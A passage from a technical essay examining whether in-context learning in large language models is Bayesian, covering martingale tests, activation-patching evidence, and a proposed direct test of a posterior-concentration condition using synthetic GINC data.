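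*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests off-the-shelf language models using the martingale property, which doesn't require assuming a particular list of concepts. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian model's forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for any later one. Generating the observations in between can't change the forecast on average, because they contain no new information.

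For example, someone who starts with a flat prior over a coin's bias and sees seven heads in ten flips assigns probability 8/12 to heads on the next flip. If they imagine that flip and update on it, their probability of heads on the following flip becomes 9/13 after heads or 8/13 after tails. Weighted by the probability of each imagined outcome, the average is (8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 8/12, the same as before.

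Falck and colleagues gave the models three kinds of data: coin flips, normally distributed numbers, and sentences about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They then had the models generate many continuations and compared these with continuations from an exact Bayesian model.

| Data | Observations in the prompt | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | most models passed; GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases |
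| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | failures were more frequent |
| Normal numbers | 100 | 50 | every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patient records | 80 | 40 | both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated |

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. Their tests count against the claim that the models treat such data as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but they don't refute the account of Xie and colleagues, in which a prompt is part of a document and the order of its tokens matters. If a list of coin flips in a document ends with probability 0.01 after each flip, it ends within 25 flips 22% of the time and within 100 flips 63% of the time. An exact model of such documents would also stop generating flips. Falck and colleagues make a similar calculation about accumulating deviations, which is why they kept most continuations short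 and removed outliers. The failures on normally distributed numbers and patient records are therefore harder to explain this way than those on long runs of coin flips.

A Bayesian passes the test at every stage of learning, so passing it wouldn't show that the posterior had concentrated. But the same continuations can be used to estimate a posterior, which a single forecast can't. A forecast of 0.70 for heads could come from the earlier posterior of 90% for coin A and 10% for coin B, or from certainty about one coin with a bias of 0.70. In the first case, about nine in ten continuations of 100 flips would have around 75 heads and the rest around 25. In the second, nearly all would have between 60 and 80.

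Falck and colleagues used the spread of such estimates to test how fast uncertainty shrinks as a prompt includes more flips of a fair coin. It shrank at close to the Bayesian rate for the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B, but more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also too certain after only a few flips. The experiment tests concentration on a neighbourhood of one bias rather than on a single concept. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Later coin-flip studies by Gupta and co-authors (2025) and Samanta and co-authors (2026) also found only roughly Bayesian forecasts.

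### Evidence from inside the network

Tang and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B for information about the task, using prompts whose examples shared a relation between facts. They ran the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one whose examples did not consistently share the relation. They then copied part of the model's internal activity from the clean run into the corrupted run, a method called activation patching.

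The internal state at each position has 4,096 dimensions. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to the corruption, while copying all the other dimensions restored none. Copying the subspace from a prompt about a different relation shifted the answers towards that relation. Copying random subspaces of the same size or subspaces from other tasks had little effect.

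These results show that a small part of the network's state carries information about the task and influences the answer. They don't measure the model's uncertainty, because the subspace might contain one chosen relation or a weighted average of several, and either could restore the accuracy. Tang and colleagues also say they haven't recovered the whole mechanism.

Other researchers have looked for the posterior itself in the network's activations. According to Cagnetta and Christensen, a 2024 study by Shai and co-authors found that transformers trained on next-token prediction represent their beliefs about hidden structure linearly, so a weighted sum of the activations can recover them. Cagnetta and Christensen also cite work from 2025 and 2026 on mixtures of hidden Markov models. This approach is promising for testing whether the posterior concentrates, because the experimenter can compute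 the exact posterior and compare it with the one recovered from the network.

A method for choosing examples offers an easier measurement. *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (Bhaila, Van and colleagues, 2024) adds new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trains only their embeddings, so that placing the tokens before an input helps the model predict the right label. It then ranks candidate examples by the probability that the model gives these concept tokens after each one. Tracking this probability as a prompt gets longer could show whether the evidence for a task is growing. This probability wouldn't be a posterior in the sense of Xie and colleagues, because the tokens were added after pretraining and so have no prior from the training documents.

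### What a direct test would measure

A direct test of Condition 1 requires concepts whose transition probabilities the experimenter has chosen. For each rival concept, the experimenter can calculate the evidence for θ* within each example, the extra mismatch penalty for θ* at the joins, and the threshold in Condition 1. The experimenter can then vary the evidence and the mismatch penalty separately, train a network on each version of the data, and measure the weight it gives to θ* as the prompt gets longer.

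The biography and directory concepts suggest suitable values. Their line breaks favoured the directory by 3.00 nats per example, while the delimiter term in Condition 1 was at least 5.99 nats.

| Evidence for the biography concept, per example | Exact posterior in the long run | Condition 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | settles on the directory | fails |
| 4 nats | settles on the biography concept | fails |
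| 12 nats | settles on the biography concept | can hold |

A network that computes the exact posterior would switch concepts between the first two rows. A network that chose the biography concept even in the first row would be giving line breaks less weight than the mixture does, perhaps because it had learned something general about lists in training. We would learn little from success in the third row alone, because the theorem and the exact posterior agree there.

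An experimenter can measure the weight using inputs for which the two concepts make different forecasts. If a nationality follows a name with probability 0.8 under one concept and 0.1 under the other, a forecast of 0.62 from the network implies a weight of (0.62 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 0.74, for the first. The concepts should also differ after at least one other kind of token. If the network's forecast there implies a different weight, the network isn't averaging these two concepts. It would also help to include a rival that gives the same answers as θ* but different inputs, because measuring accuracy can't show whether the network has ruled it out.

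The divergences are easy to calculate for GINC but can't be calculated for a commercial language model, because nobody has a list of its concepts. For GINC's longest prompts, the standard algorithm for hidden Markov models finds the exact posterior over the five concepts with about 36 million multiplications, which takes a laptop well under a second.
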